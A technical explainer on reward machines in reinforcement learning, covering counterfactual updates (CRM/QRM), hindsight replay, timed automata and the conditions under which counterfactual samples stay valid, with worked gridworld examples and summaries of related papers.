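# Learning faster with reward machines: counterfactual updates, options per edge, and automaton-based reward shaping

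## Reward machines and the learning problem they create

A reward machine is a finite automaton that specifies the reward in reinforcement learning, where an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The automaton moves between a small number of states as high-level events occur, such as the agent picking up a cup of coffee, and it outputs a reward at every step. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea.

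Most learning algorithms treat the reward function as a black box. The agent observes the reward for each step but not the rule that produces it. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) see little reason for this. The environment's dynamics may be unknown, but someone had to program the reward function, even for a robot in the physical world. An agent with access to that program could know from the start that its task has two stages and which event ends each. Methods built on this idea aim to reach a good policy with less experience. Whether they reach the same policy that slower learning would have found depends on the method.

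### Q-learning in a Markov decision process

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set S of states, a set A of actions, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), a reward function r(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ ∈ (0, 1]. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, what happens next doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Some states may be terminal, and the episode ends when the agent reaches one.

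A policy π(a | s) assigns a probability to each action in each state. The discounted return of an episode is the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and an optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. Discounting favours speed. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the twentieth step contributes 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14, while the same reward on the tenth step contributes about 0.39.

Q-learning estimates a number q(s, a) for every state and action: the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. In its tabular form the algorithm keeps one table entry per pair. After each step it moves the entry part of the way towards a target:

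q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r(s, a, s′) + γ max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and α is the learning rate. If s′ is terminal, the target is the reward alone.

The target uses the best next action according to the table, whether or not the agent takes it. Q-learning is therefore an off-policy method, meaning that it can learn about the optimal policy from steps that another policy generated. The agent commonly follows an ε-greedy policy, which takes a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. Tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy in the limit if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably. For large or continuous state spaces, a deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network. It is still off-policy but loses the convergence guarantee.

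### A task with a memory

The standard example in this literature is a small office floor laid out as a grid. The agent moves one cell at a time north, south, east or west. Some cells have coffee, one is the office, and others hold decorations, which break if the agent steps on them. The task is to deliver coffee to the office without stepping on a decoration. The agent receives a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise.

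Suppose the state is the agent's cell, and the agent steps from a neighbouring cell into the office. This step earns a reward of 1 if the agent picked up coffee earlier in the episode and 0 otherwise. The triple (s, a, s′) is the same in both cases, so no reward function over grid cells can produce both rewards, and the reward is therefore non-Markovian with respect to the grid.

A policy over grid cells has the same problem. In a corridor between the coffee and the office, the right move is towards the coffee before the pick-up and towards the office after it. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) note in *LTL and Beyond* that under such rewards, optimal behaviour may have to depend on the whole history of states and actions. Learning a separate action for every history is infeasible, because four possible moves per step give about a trillion action sequences of length twenty. But in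 this task, the only fact about the past that matters while the episode lasts is whether the agent has coffee.

### The machine and its labelling function

A reward machine stores this kind of fact. It is defined over a vocabulary P of events, here coffee, office and decoration. A labelling function L(s, a, s′) returns the set of events that occurred in an environment transition. A step onto a coffee cell yields {coffee}, and a step onto a bare cell yields the empty set. The programmer supplies this function, and Toro Icarte and colleagues assume it is always correct.

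In their formulation a reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩ with these parts:

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ in U is the initial one.
- F is a set of terminal states, disjoint from U. It is empty for a task that never ends.
- δᵤ(u, σ) is the transition function. It gives the next machine state when the machine is in u and the set of events σ occurs.
- δᵣ(u) is the state-reward function. It gives, for each machine state, a whole reward function over environment transitions (s, a, s′).

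In a simple reward machine, δᵣ(u, σ) is a number that depends only on the machine state and the events. Simple machines are a special case of the general kind and are enough for the coffee task. The general form is needed when the reward also depends on details outside the vocabulary, such as when a robot receives a small penalty at each step for the force it applies to its joints.

At the start of each step, the agent is in environment state s and the machine is in state u. The agent takes action a and arrives in s′. The labelling function maps this transition to a set of events σ. The machine then outputs the reward for u and σ and moves to u′ = δᵤ(u, σ).

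The coffee machine has two non-terminal states, u₀ (no coffee yet) and u₁ (has coffee). Camacho and colleagues draw all of its edges, and with terminal states in place of their absorbing ones the machine is this:

| Machine state | Events in the step | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | coffee, no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | neither coffee nor decoration | u₀ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | terminal (failure) | 0 |
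| u₁ | office, no decoration | terminal (success) | 1 |
| u₁ | neither office nor decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | decoration | terminal (failure) | 0 |

If the agent walks into the office without coffee, the machine stays in u₀ and the agent earns nothing. Once the machine is in u₁, visiting the coffee again has no effect.

Published definitions vary a little. The 2018 version attached reward functions to transitions, computed labels from the new environment state alone, and had no terminal states. When the agent broke a decoration, the 2018 reward machine for the coffee task moved to a state from which no reward could follow. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) uses terminal states and assigns a numeric reward to each combination of machine state and set of events, so its definition is the same as that of the simple reward machine. *Skill Machines* (2022) allows only rewards of 0 and 1. These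 differences don't affect which policies are best in the coffee task, but the treatment of terminal states matters for some methods built on reward machines.

A reward machine is a finite automaton, so its finite memory limits what it can express. It can give different rewards for the same step after different histories, provided that a finite set of regular expressions can distinguish those histories. It can represent sequences, loops and tasks whose steps can be done in either order, but it can't keep an unbounded count of visits to a cell. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) likewise describes reward machines as being as expressive as regular expressions. It describes them as less expressive than linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements such as "always avoid decorations", because LTL can also describe infinite sequences.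 Camacho and colleagues show how to translate several formal languages into reward machines, including versions of LTL for finite sequences, so nobody has to draw the automaton by hand. For the temporal logics, however, the automaton can in the worst case be doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

### Product states and the cross-product baseline

A product state is a pair (s, u) of an environment state and a machine state. Over such pairs the coffee reward is Markovian again: stepping into the office from (s, u₁) pays 1, and the same step from (s, u₀) pays 0. The pairs form an ordinary MDP, whose transition probabilities are

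p((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

Any policy over product states earns the same expected return in this MDP as in the original environment with the machine attached. So an optimal policy is a policy over product states that maximizes expected discounted return under the machine's own reward.

In this formula, all the randomness comes from the environment, because the machine's current state u, together with s, a and s′, determines its next state. The probability p(s′ | s, a) does not depend on u, so carrying coffee, for example, does not change where a step leads.

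The obvious way to learn is to run a standard algorithm on product states and leave it at that. This is the cross-product baseline. With tabular Q-learning, the agent keeps an entry q(s, u, a) for every product state and action, chooses its action by looking at both s and u, observes s′, computes the reward and u′ from the machine, and makes one update:

q(s, u, a) ← q(s, u, a) + α [ r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′) − q(s, u, a) ]

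If either s′ or u′ is terminal, the target is again the reward alone. The baseline works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and keeps any guarantee that algorithm has, so tabular Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy. The table grows only modestly. For example, a grid of 100 cells with the coffee machine has 200 non-terminal product states.

Its weakness is sparse reward. If every entry starts at zero, every target is zero and no entry changes until the agent completes its first delivery. The agent learns nothing even from breaking a decoration, since the resulting target of 0 is the same as every other target. It has to make the first delivery by chance, finding the coffee and then the office without hitting any decoration. With α = 0.5, that delivery raises a single entry to 0.5. The next time the agent passes through the preceding product state and takes the same action,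 the entry for that state and action rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Value therefore spreads back from the office to the coffee, and then to the start, over many episodes.

On longer tasks, the baseline may never start to learn. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested it with DDPG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, on a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints. The reward machine gave a reward of 1,000 for each completed lap between two points, minus the small penalty for force. After 30 million steps and more than three days of computation, DDPG had found no policy better than random.

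The baseline also leaves most of the machine unused. When an agent without coffee happens to enter the office, Q-learning updates only the entry for u₀, even though the table of edges shows that the same movement would have completed the task in u₁.

### Three methods and where they came from

Reward machines were introduced in 2018 together with Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state and uses every step to update all of them. QRM generalised an earlier algorithm for tasks written in linear temporal logic (LTL), from *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018). A year later Camacho and colleagues added reward shaping, which gives the agent intermediate rewards computed from a potential, a number assigned to each machine state. The journal version of *Reward Machines*, published in 2022,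 introduced counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) and hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) in their present form. CRM recasts QRM with a single Q-function, and in the tabular case the two make identical updates. HRM learns one option, a sub-policy with its own rule for starting and stopping, for each edge of the machine. The 2018 experiments had used a hierarchy with hand-picked options only as a baseline.

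### What "changing the optimal policy" can mean

People use this phrase for three different effects, and a method can have one without the others.

A method that alters the reward may change the objective, since a policy that was best under the old reward need not be best under the new one. Suppose a designer tries to help the coffee agent by adding a reward of 0.5 for every visit to a coffee cell. With γ = 0.9, an agent that keeps stepping off the coffee cell and back on forever collects a return of about 2.6, counted from its first visit. Delivery gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so the optimal policy is now to never deliver.

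A method may instead restrict the policies that the learner can represent. This leaves the reward unchanged, but the smaller set of policies may not include the best one. In that case, more experience does not help, because the learner can only converge to the best policy in the set.

A method may instead change only the data used for learning. The reward and the set of policies stay the same, but some table entries receive more updates or receive them sooner. As long as the added data are consistent with the environment and the machine, the optimum for tabular Q-learning is unchanged. The agent may still learn a different policy in practice, because training stops after finitely many steps, several policies may tie for best, and a neural network that cannot fit every value exactly will fit best where it has the most data.

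Counterfactual updates change only the data the agent learns from. Options restrict the policies it can follow, because it commits to one sub-policy until the machine state changes or the episode ends. Shaping changes the reward and therefore the objective, although Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

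## Updating every machine state from one step of experience

Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) lets an agent learn about every machine state from each step it takes. After each step, the agent uses the machine's table of edges to look up the reward and next machine state for every state the machine could have been in. CRM turns each result into a training sample for an off-policy learning algorithm.

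### The procedure

With tabular Q-learning, the method of Toro Icarte and colleagues repeats these steps until the episode ends:

1. In environment state s and machine state u, choose an action a from the entries for (s, u), for example with an ε-greedy policy.
2. Take the action and observe the new environment state s′.
3. Compute the set of events σ = L(s, a, s′).
4. For every non-terminal machine state ū, compute the reward r̄ = δᵣ(ū)(s, a, s′) and the successor ū′ = δᵤ(ū, σ).
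5. Update the entry q(s, ū, a) for every ū.
6. Continue from s′ and the real successor u′ = δᵤ(u, σ).

The samples from step 4 form the set

{ (s, ū, a, r̄, s′, ū′) : ū ∈ U }

and the update in step 5 is the usual one with ū in place of u:

q(s, ū, a) ← q(s, ū, a) + α [ r̄ + γ max q(s′, ū′, a′) − q(s, ū, a) ]

If s′ or ū′ is terminal, the target is r̄ alone. The sample with ū = u is the step the agent took. The other samples are counterfactual, keeping the observed s, a and s′ and changing only the machine state, its successor and the reward. The code differs from the cross-product baseline by two lines, one that builds the set of samples and one that loops over it.

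Counterfactual samples do not affect the episode. If the successor ū′ of some other machine state is terminal but the real successor u′ is not, the agent continues from u′.

### The coffee example

This example uses the coffee machine with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and every entry at 0. The agent has no coffee and steps east into the office from the adjacent cell. The table shows what each method does with this step.

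| Machine state | Next machine state | Reward | Target | Entry after the baseline's update | Entry after CRM's updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (real) | u₀ | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u₁ (counterfactual) | terminal (success) | 1 | 1 | 0 (no update) | 0.5 |

The baseline learns nothing about u₁, but CRM records that the same move would have earned a reward if the agent had been carrying coffee. Making the same move a second time raises the entry for u₁ to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75, and a third time raises it to 0.875. After n visits it is 1 − 0.5ⁿ. All three visits can happen in one episode, because entering the office without coffee doesn't end it.

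The value then spreads to earlier cells. Suppose that after the third visit the agent, still without coffee, walks into the cell west of the office from the cell before it. The target for u₁ is 0.9 × 0.875, or about 0.79, so the entry for that move rises from 0 to about 0.39. By wandering the floor without coffee, the agent gradually learns how to reach the office when it has coffee.

These directions also help the agent learn to fetch the coffee. When it first steps onto a coffee cell, the machine moves from u₀ to u₁, and the target for that move is 0.9 times the highest value in the coffee cell under u₁. If that value is already positive, picking up coffee gains a positive value before the agent has made any delivery. Unlike the baseline agent, this one can discover the two places in either order and in different episodes.

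This advantage depends on the layout. If the only route to the office passed through the coffee cell, the agent would never enter the office in u₀, and it would find no reward for u₁ until the first real delivery. Toro Icarte and colleagues designed a task of this kind. A simulated robot has to pass five points along a line, and only the last one gives a large reward. The robot can't reach the last point without passing the others, so relabelling its steps doesn't make the reward easier to find.

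### Why the values converge

Toro Icarte and colleagues proved in 2022 that CRM with tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy in the limit, as long as the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. Their proof is short because Watkins and Dayan's standard convergence proof for Q-learning already covers this case. The standard proof requires the samples used to update each Q-value to follow the true transition probabilities. For q(s, ū, a), this means that the successor (s′, ū′) must occur with probability p(s′ | s, a). CRM meets this requirement because the environment generates s′ with that probability whatever state the machine is actually in.

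Suppose the floor is slippery, so a step east succeeds only 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. An agent with coffee in the cell west of the office would then complete the delivery in 80% of its attempts. An agent without coffee would also enter the office in 80% of its attempts, so counterfactual samples give the entry for u₁ the same mixture of outcomes as real ones would. The samples for different machine states are correlated because they share one s′, but this does no harm, since the samples for any single entry are still right on average.

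The argument also requires CRM to use every outcome. If an algorithm kept a counterfactual sample only when s′ was favorable, the entry would average over only those outcomes and converge to too high a value.

For the baseline, visiting every state-action pair means taking every action in every product state. Each time the agent takes action a in environment state s, CRM updates q(s, ū, a) for all machine states ū, so the agent only has to try every action in every environment state, whatever the machine state. On a grid of 100 cells with four moves, the baseline has to cover 800 combinations for the coffee task and CRM has to cover 400. With CRM, the agent never has to carry coffee into a remote corner to learn the way from there to the office.

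CRM and the baseline learn about the same product MDP, so they converge to the same table. This assumes that the machine state does not influence the environment, since otherwise some of the generated samples would be false.

### CRM and QRM

QRM applies the same idea to its separate Q-functions, one function qᵤ per machine state. After every step it makes this update to each of them:

qᵤ(s, a) ← qᵤ(s, a) + α [ δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′) + γ max qᵤ′(s′, a′) − qᵤ(s, a) ], where u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′))

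The maximum uses the Q-function of the successor machine state u′, because the agent would use that function to choose its next action. In the tabular case, these updates are the same as CRM's, because the table q(s, u, a) consists of one function qᵤ for each machine state u.

Toro Icarte and colleagues designed QRM in 2018 to learn several tasks at once. Their office example has three reward machines, for delivering coffee, for patrolling four locations, and for delivering both coffee and mail. The machines have 13 states in total under the 2018 paper's definition, and every step updates all 13 Q-functions. An agent that passes the office while patrolling therefore learns something about both deliveries. CRM can share experience between tasks in the same way. The number of updates per step grows with the total number of machine states, and for very large collections they suggest updating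 only a random subset at each step.

The two algorithms differ when neural networks replace the table. QRM trains one network per machine state, and each network's targets come from the others. CRM trains a single network that covers all machine states. Toro Icarte and colleagues compared the two in the water world, a box of moving coloured balls that the agent must touch in a given order. CRM performed about as well as QRM but needed a much larger network to do so. Each QRM network had six layers of 64 units, while the CRM network had three layers of 1,024. Counting only the weights between hidden layers, the CRM network had about 2.1 million weights, roughly a hundred times the 20,000 in each QRM network.

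The case for CRM is mainly practical, since it works with any off-policy algorithm that can take the machine state as part of its input. Toro Icarte and colleagues found it unclear how to combine QRM's separate networks with DDPG, so they report no QRM results for continuous actions.

### Replay buffers and neural networks

A deep Q-network stores recent experience in a replay buffer and trains on random batches drawn from it. CRM adds |U| samples to the buffer after each step instead of one, and the training code stays the same. The same change works for DDPG.

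The replay buffer and batch size should grow with the number of machine states, |U|. In the water world, Toro Icarte and colleagues gave the baseline a buffer of 50,000 samples and batches of 32, and multiplied both by |U| for CRM. With a five-state machine, CRM would fill the baseline's buffer after 10,000 environment steps and start discarding old experience five times sooner than the baseline.

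The convergence theorem doesn't carry over to networks, because deep Q-learning has no such guarantee. When one network represents both u₀ and u₁, an update for u₁ can also shift the values for u₀, which doesn't happen in a table. CRM also pairs every environment state the agent visits with every machine state, including pairs that the agent rarely or never occupies. These extra pairs are harmless in a table, but they use some of a network's capacity, which may be part of the reason CRM needed the larger network.

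Separate networks don't remove the problem entirely. In 2018 Toro Icarte and colleagues worried that training one sub-policy on experience gathered for a different task might destabilise deep Q-learning. They saw no sign of this in the water world, but that is only one domain.

### Why on-policy methods can't use the samples directly

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely if high returns followed it. They are usually on-policy, meaning they learn from what the current policy has just done. Counterfactual samples cause two difficulties for these methods.

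A single step doesn't contain a return, which is the sum of all later rewards. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, point out that a policy-gradient method needs this sum, so it needs whole trajectories whose machine states follow from one another. They construct these by starting the automaton in a different state and running the recorded environment states through it again. Each recorded trajectory yields one relabelled trajectory per initial automaton state.

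The other difficulty, which remains even with whole trajectories, is that the agent chose its actions for the machine state it was really in. If the agent walks away from the office to fetch coffee, and the algorithm relabels the walk as if the agent already had coffee, the return of the relabelled trajectory measures how well a coffee-fetching policy does at delivering. That return is a poor estimate of how well the agent's own policy for u₁ would do. Q-learning avoids this problem because it is off-policy.

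Importance sampling can in principle correct the mismatch by weighting each action according to how likely the policy would have been to choose it in the relabelled state. Voloshin and colleagues feed their relabelled trajectories to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method, and clip its importance weights to between 0.6 and 1.4. Clipping keeps the updates stable but makes any such correction partial at best. Voloshin and colleagues don't prove that the combination converges, so their evidence for it is experimental.

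### Automata for tasks that never end

Voloshin and colleagues developed their replay method for full LTL, including tasks like visiting two zones in turn forever. They translate each formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. A run satisfies the formula if it visits an accepting state infinitely often.

Some of these automata have jump transitions, which the agent triggers by choice, without any event in the environment. For the task "eventually reach the yellow zone and stay there", the automaton starts in state 0, and the agent may jump to the accepting state 1 at any moment. Jumping commits the agent to staying in the zone. If it is outside at any later step, the automaton enters a sink state it can't leave.

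For Q-learning, the method generates the same samples as CRM and adds one for every jump available in every automaton state. A jump doesn't change the environment's state, so these extra samples involve no randomness and are always correct. For policy gradients, the method inserts jumps into the relabelled trajectories wherever the automaton allows them. A 20-step trajectory for the yellow-zone task gives about 20 variants, one for each moment at which the agent could have jumped.

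The same work also changes the objective, separately from the replay. The agent receives a reward of 1 at each visit to an accepting state, and the discount applies only at those visits. Ordinary discounting can favour the wrong policy. Suppose a safe action always leads to an accepting state every second step. A risky action leads to an accepting state at every step with probability 0.6, and otherwise never leads to one. With ordinary discounting and γ = 0.9, the safe action has a value of about 5.3 and the risky action 6, so an optimal agent chooses the risky action. Under the modified discounting, the safe action has a value of 10 and the risky action 6, so the agent chooses the safe one.

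Voloshin and colleagues trained agents with and without the replay method on seven combinations of environment and task, with 10 random seeds each. The environments were two gridworlds, a continuous two-dimensional world and a simplified driving simulator called Carlo. The replay method clearly improved the learning curves everywhere except in Carlo, and they do not explain the exception. The gains appeared with both Q-learning and PPO, which suggests that the relabelled trajectories are useful despite the mismatch in how the agent chose its actions.

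They describe CRM as a special case of their method, limited to finite tasks and discrete actions. But CRM isn't limited to discrete actions, since Toro Icarte and colleagues had already run it with DDPG on a robot with continuous actions. Their method's new parts are the jumps and the whole trajectories for policy gradients.

### Clocks and delays

A reward machine can record that the agent got coffee before reaching the office, but it cannot directly measure the time between the two events. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to the machine, so an edge can carry a condition such as "at most 14 time units since the start". Each product state now includes the clock values, and each action includes how long the agent chooses to wait before taking it.

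This makes the learning problem much larger. In one taxi task, an environment with 500 states and a timed machine with six states combine into 51,000 product states when the clocks count whole units. Real-valued clocks, approximated by values close to whole numbers, raise the total to about 1.4 million.

Roy and colleagues' version of CRM varies the clock values and the delay as well as the machine state. These samples are valid in their model because waiting has no effect on the environment, but there are too many to use them all. A single clock that counts to 14 and delays of up to 14 already give 240 combinations for each machine state. The researchers therefore consider only clock values within a fixed distance, typically less than 5, of the real ones, and only delays that satisfy the condition on some edge.

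In their experiments, they also keep only the 15 samples with the highest rewards for each transition. If rewards depend on random outcomes, this could bias the learned values upwards, because the kept samples would over-represent good outcomes. Their convergence theorem covers Q-learning on the product states but not the counterfactual samples.

Their ablation varied only the clocks and delays and kept the machine state fixed, which separates the new samples from those of ordinary CRM. They tested it on the taxi task and on Frozen Lake, a gridworld where actions succeed 80% of the time, and averaged the results over 10 runs. The extra samples led to higher returns and shorter episodes in both environments, with both whole-number and real-valued clocks. These results are good evidence that the samples help on tasks of this size, but they don't show how the filter for high rewards affects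 the final policy.

### Combining CRM with hindsight replay

CRM can't generate rewarded experience if the agent never triggers the event that earns the reward. For example, a car that never reaches its parking space earns no reward under any machine state. Hindsight experience replay (HER), from 2017, handles this case by relabeling a failed trajectory as if the place the agent reached had been the goal. A network that takes the goal as an input can then learn from failed attempts how to reach places in general.

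CRM and HER relabel different things. Toro Icarte and colleagues noted that CRM handles tasks with loops or with objects to avoid, which a single goal state can't express. They also noted that HER can generalise to goals not seen in training, but they knew of no way to generalise to new reward machines.

*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) combines counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) with hindsight experience replay (HER). The goal is a product state one transition away from completing the task. The method makes one copy of each recorded trajectory per automaton state, as in CRM, then applies HER to the real trajectory and the copies, using the last state of each as its substitute goal. An automaton with |Q| states yields 2|Q| artificial trajectories for each real one.

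HER needs goals that the network can compare with states, but reward machine events usually come from a labelling function that doesn't provide such goals. Olivieri and colleagues instead write the events as formulas over the state variables. For example, (x − x₁)² + (y − y₁)² < r² means that the agent is within distance r of the point (x₁, y₁). A general-purpose solver checks the formulas, so nobody has to program a labelling function by hand.

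HER chooses its substitute goal based on where the trajectory ended. This is harmless in a deterministic environment, but in a random one it can make an action look more reliable than it is, because the action leads to the goal every time in the relabelled data. The convergence theorem for CRM therefore doesn't extend to CRM combined with HER.

Olivieri and colleagues compared plain DDPG, CRM, HER and the combination on four tasks in which the agent steers a car around an empty car park, with 20 runs each. Plain DDPG failed completely on the harder tasks. CRM performed about as well as the best methods when the automaton's structure made the task difficult, but it fell behind when the goal was hard to find. HER gave mixed results. The combination was at or near the top on all four tasks, and they report that it was the only method to learn a successful policy on the hardest one. But they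 also list that task among those where HER alone performs well, so it is unclear how much better the combination did there.

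## Checking that the counterfactual updates are true

CRM's counterfactual updates are correct under two conditions:

- The environment's next state does not depend on the machine state, so p(s′ | s, u, a) = p(s′ | s, a) for every u.
- The label depends only on the observed transition, so L(s, a, s′) gives the events that would have occurred in any machine state.

The convergence theorem for CRM requires that s′ be a fair sample and that the label be correct. A wrong label can give the wrong successor ū′ even when s′ is a fair sample. The formal definition of a reward machine assumes both conditions, but in practice they fail when the environment state leaves out something that matters, such as whether a parcel is still on the floor.

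### If the dynamics depend on the machine state

Let pᵤ(s′ | s, a) be the true transition probabilities in machine state u. Each time the agent takes action a in s, CRM updates the entries of all machine states with the same s′, which came from the dynamics of the real one. Let w(u | s, a) be the long-run share of these occasions on which the machine was in u. The samples for every entry then follow the average

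p̄(s′ | s, a) = Σᵤ w(u | s, a) pᵤ(s′ | s, a)

If the exploration policy is fixed, so that the shares settle, tabular Q-learning converges to the solution of

q(s, ū, a) = Σ p̄(s′ | s, a) [ r̄ + γ max q(s′, ū′, a′) ]

where the sum is over s′. These are the optimal values for a fictitious environment with the same averaged dynamics in every machine state. Even the entry for the real machine state is wrong, because samples from the other states also feed into it.

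Suppose the coffee robot stands in front of the office door. It always gets through without coffee, but with coffee it gets through one time in five and otherwise stays where it is. A side entrance takes two steps and always works. With γ = 0.9, the side entrance is worth 0.9 to a robot with coffee. The door is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.85, since the best move after a failed attempt is the side entrance, so the robot should use the side entrance from the start.

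If the robot makes three quarters of its attempts at the door without coffee, the success rate in CRM's samples is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 80%. The door's value then solves q = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × q, which gives about 0.98, and the robot chooses the door. More training under the same exploration policy doesn't correct this. The estimate drops below 0.9 only if the robot is carrying coffee in more than about two thirds of the attempts, so the learned policy depends on how the robot explores.

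The cross-product baseline avoids this error. It updates q(s, u, a) only with steps taken in u, and the product states still form an MDP, with transition probabilities that depend on u.

### Boxes that vanish

*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the second condition fails. An agent on a grid collects boxes and takes them to a station one at a time, earning a reward of 1 for completing the task. When the agent enters a box's cell, it collects the box, and the cell stays empty for the rest of the episode.

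With two boxes, the machine has seven non-terminal states. Both boxes are waiting in u₀. In u₁ the agent is carrying box 1, and in u₄ it has delivered box 2 and still has to fetch box 1. Suppose the environment state is just the agent's cell. After collecting box 1, the agent walks off and later crosses the same cell again. The cell is empty, so no event occurs, and CRM generates these samples:

| Machine state | Successor according to CRM | Correct successor |
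|---|---|---|
| u₁ (real) | u₁ | u₁ |
| u₀ (counterfactual) | u₀ | u₁, because box 1 would still be there |
| u₄ (counterfactual) | u₄ | the state for carrying box 1 as the last box |

The agent's movements are the same in every machine state, so the first condition holds. The problem is that the label depends on an earlier event that the transition doesn't include.

A version with one box shows how large the error can be. Suppose the station is three steps from the box. An agent that has just picked up the box expects a return of 0.9² = 0.81, so the step onto the box's cell is worth 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. Let f be the fraction of steps onto this cell that find it empty. In those samples the machine stays in u₀, and the best plan from there is to step off the cell and on again. The learned value q of the step therefore solves

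q = (1 − f) × 0.73 + f × 0.81 × q

If half the steps find the cell empty, q is about 0.61. If nine in ten do, it is about 0.27.

With several boxes, errors of this size can change the order in which the agent collects them. In an example from Levina and colleagues, the task takes 10 steps if the agent starts with box 2 and 12 if it starts with box 1. At γ = 0.9 the returns are about 0.39 and 0.31, so undervaluing the faster order by a fifth is enough to make the agent choose the slower one.

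Their remedy is to generate experience only for machine states the agent can still reach. After it collects box 1, three of the seven states remain reachable: the current one, the one where box 2 is waiting, and the one where the agent is carrying box 2. Box 1 is gone in all three, as it is in the real environment. Samples for later states are also safe before the agent collects box 1. Stepping onto the box for the first time produces an event that wouldn't occur in those later states, but those states have no edge that responds to it.

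Updating only reachable machine states produces fewer samples. The agent updates seven machine states per step at the start, then three, then two, and finally one. The initial state u₀ gets no counterfactual updates because the agent can't return to it. Levina and colleagues lose fewer samples by merging machine states that have the same subtasks left, which lets more of them count as reachable. In their other gridworld, the agent delivers coffee to several offices in any order. The offices stay in place, so every machine state can be updated throughout the episode.

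The filter doesn't help if the machine has a loop through all its states. For example, if new boxes appear after each completed round and the machine returns to u₀, every state is reachable from every other, so the false samples remain.

An alternative is to add the presence of each box to the environment state. The labelling function can then check whether a box was in the cell, so both conditions hold and CRM needs no filter, even with a loop. But the number of environment states doubles with each box. A grid of 100 cells has 400 environment states with two boxes and 25,600 with eight.

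Most of the extra product states can't occur. In the two-box task, each machine state goes with one pattern of missing boxes, so at most 700 of the 2,800 non-terminal product states can occur. The agent also shares less experience between stages. It no longer learns how to reach the station with box 2 by walking there with box 1, because the two walks now pass through different environment states.

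### Dynamics that change with the automaton

In some problems, the automaton exists to track a change in the dynamics. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) studies environments where a hidden sequence of events permanently switches the dynamics from Phase 1 to Phase 2. In its gene therapy gridworld, a patient's symptom level rises by one with probability 0.75 per step in Phase 1. Phase 2 begins once the agent has visited certain gene sites in the right order, and the level then falls by one with the same probability per step. The reward depends only on the symptom level.

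With ordinary CRM, the agent here would learn the same values as Q-learning without an automaton. The reward doesn't depend on the automaton state, so Q-table entries that differ only in that state receive equal targets and stay equal if they start equal. In the experiments of Corazza and colleagues, Q-learning ended with an average return of 32.0 per episode without the automaton state and 83.7 with it.

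The agent therefore makes counterfactual updates only between automaton states in the same phase. States in the same phase share the same transition probabilities, so the samples are valid. The agent also chooses which states to update before it sees the step's outcome, so the choice can't favour lucky outcomes.

Their agent doesn't know the automaton at first and infers it from markers, which are events that can occur in only one phase. A rise in symptoms, for example, proves that Phase 1 was still active. Until the agent has inferred the right automaton, it may predict the wrong phase. Wrongly predicting Phase 1 puts a false sample into the entries of all Phase 1 states, while wrongly predicting Phase 2 puts it into only one entry, as ordinary Q-learning would, because the inferred automaton has at most one Phase 2 state.

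These errors don't last. Corazza and colleagues prove that the phase predictions eventually become correct if the markers are reliable, the agent keeps exploring and the episodes are long enough. Q-learning then converges from whatever values the table holds at that point.

The restriction limits counterfactual updates more in some tasks than in others. Over the first 100,000 steps, each step updated an average of 1.9 automaton states in gene therapy and 5.6 in a traffic-light task. The traffic agents spent nearly all their time in Phase 1, which had six states, while the therapy agents soon spent most of theirs in the single Phase 2 state. Counterfactual updates raised the average return over this period by 4.2 points in gene therapy and 14.8 in traffic.

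### Wrong labels

A sensor that misreports events can make the samples false even when both conditions hold. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in an office grid of 108 cells, two of which have coffee. The sensor is right 99% of the time, both when coffee is present and when it is absent. If the agent is equally likely to be in any cell, a detection means coffee with a probability of only about 0.65, because 106 of the cells have no coffee. The same calculation for the "office" location, which is a single cell, gives about 0.48.

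Parac and colleagues train their agents with PPO, without counterfactual updates, but the effect of false labels on CRM follows from its procedure. A false label affects one sample in the baseline, whereas in CRM it affects the sample for every machine state that has an edge for the event. A false decoration reading gives the entries for both u₀ and u₁ a target of 0. A false office reading gives the entry for u₁ a reward of 1, even if the agent has no coffee and is far from the office.

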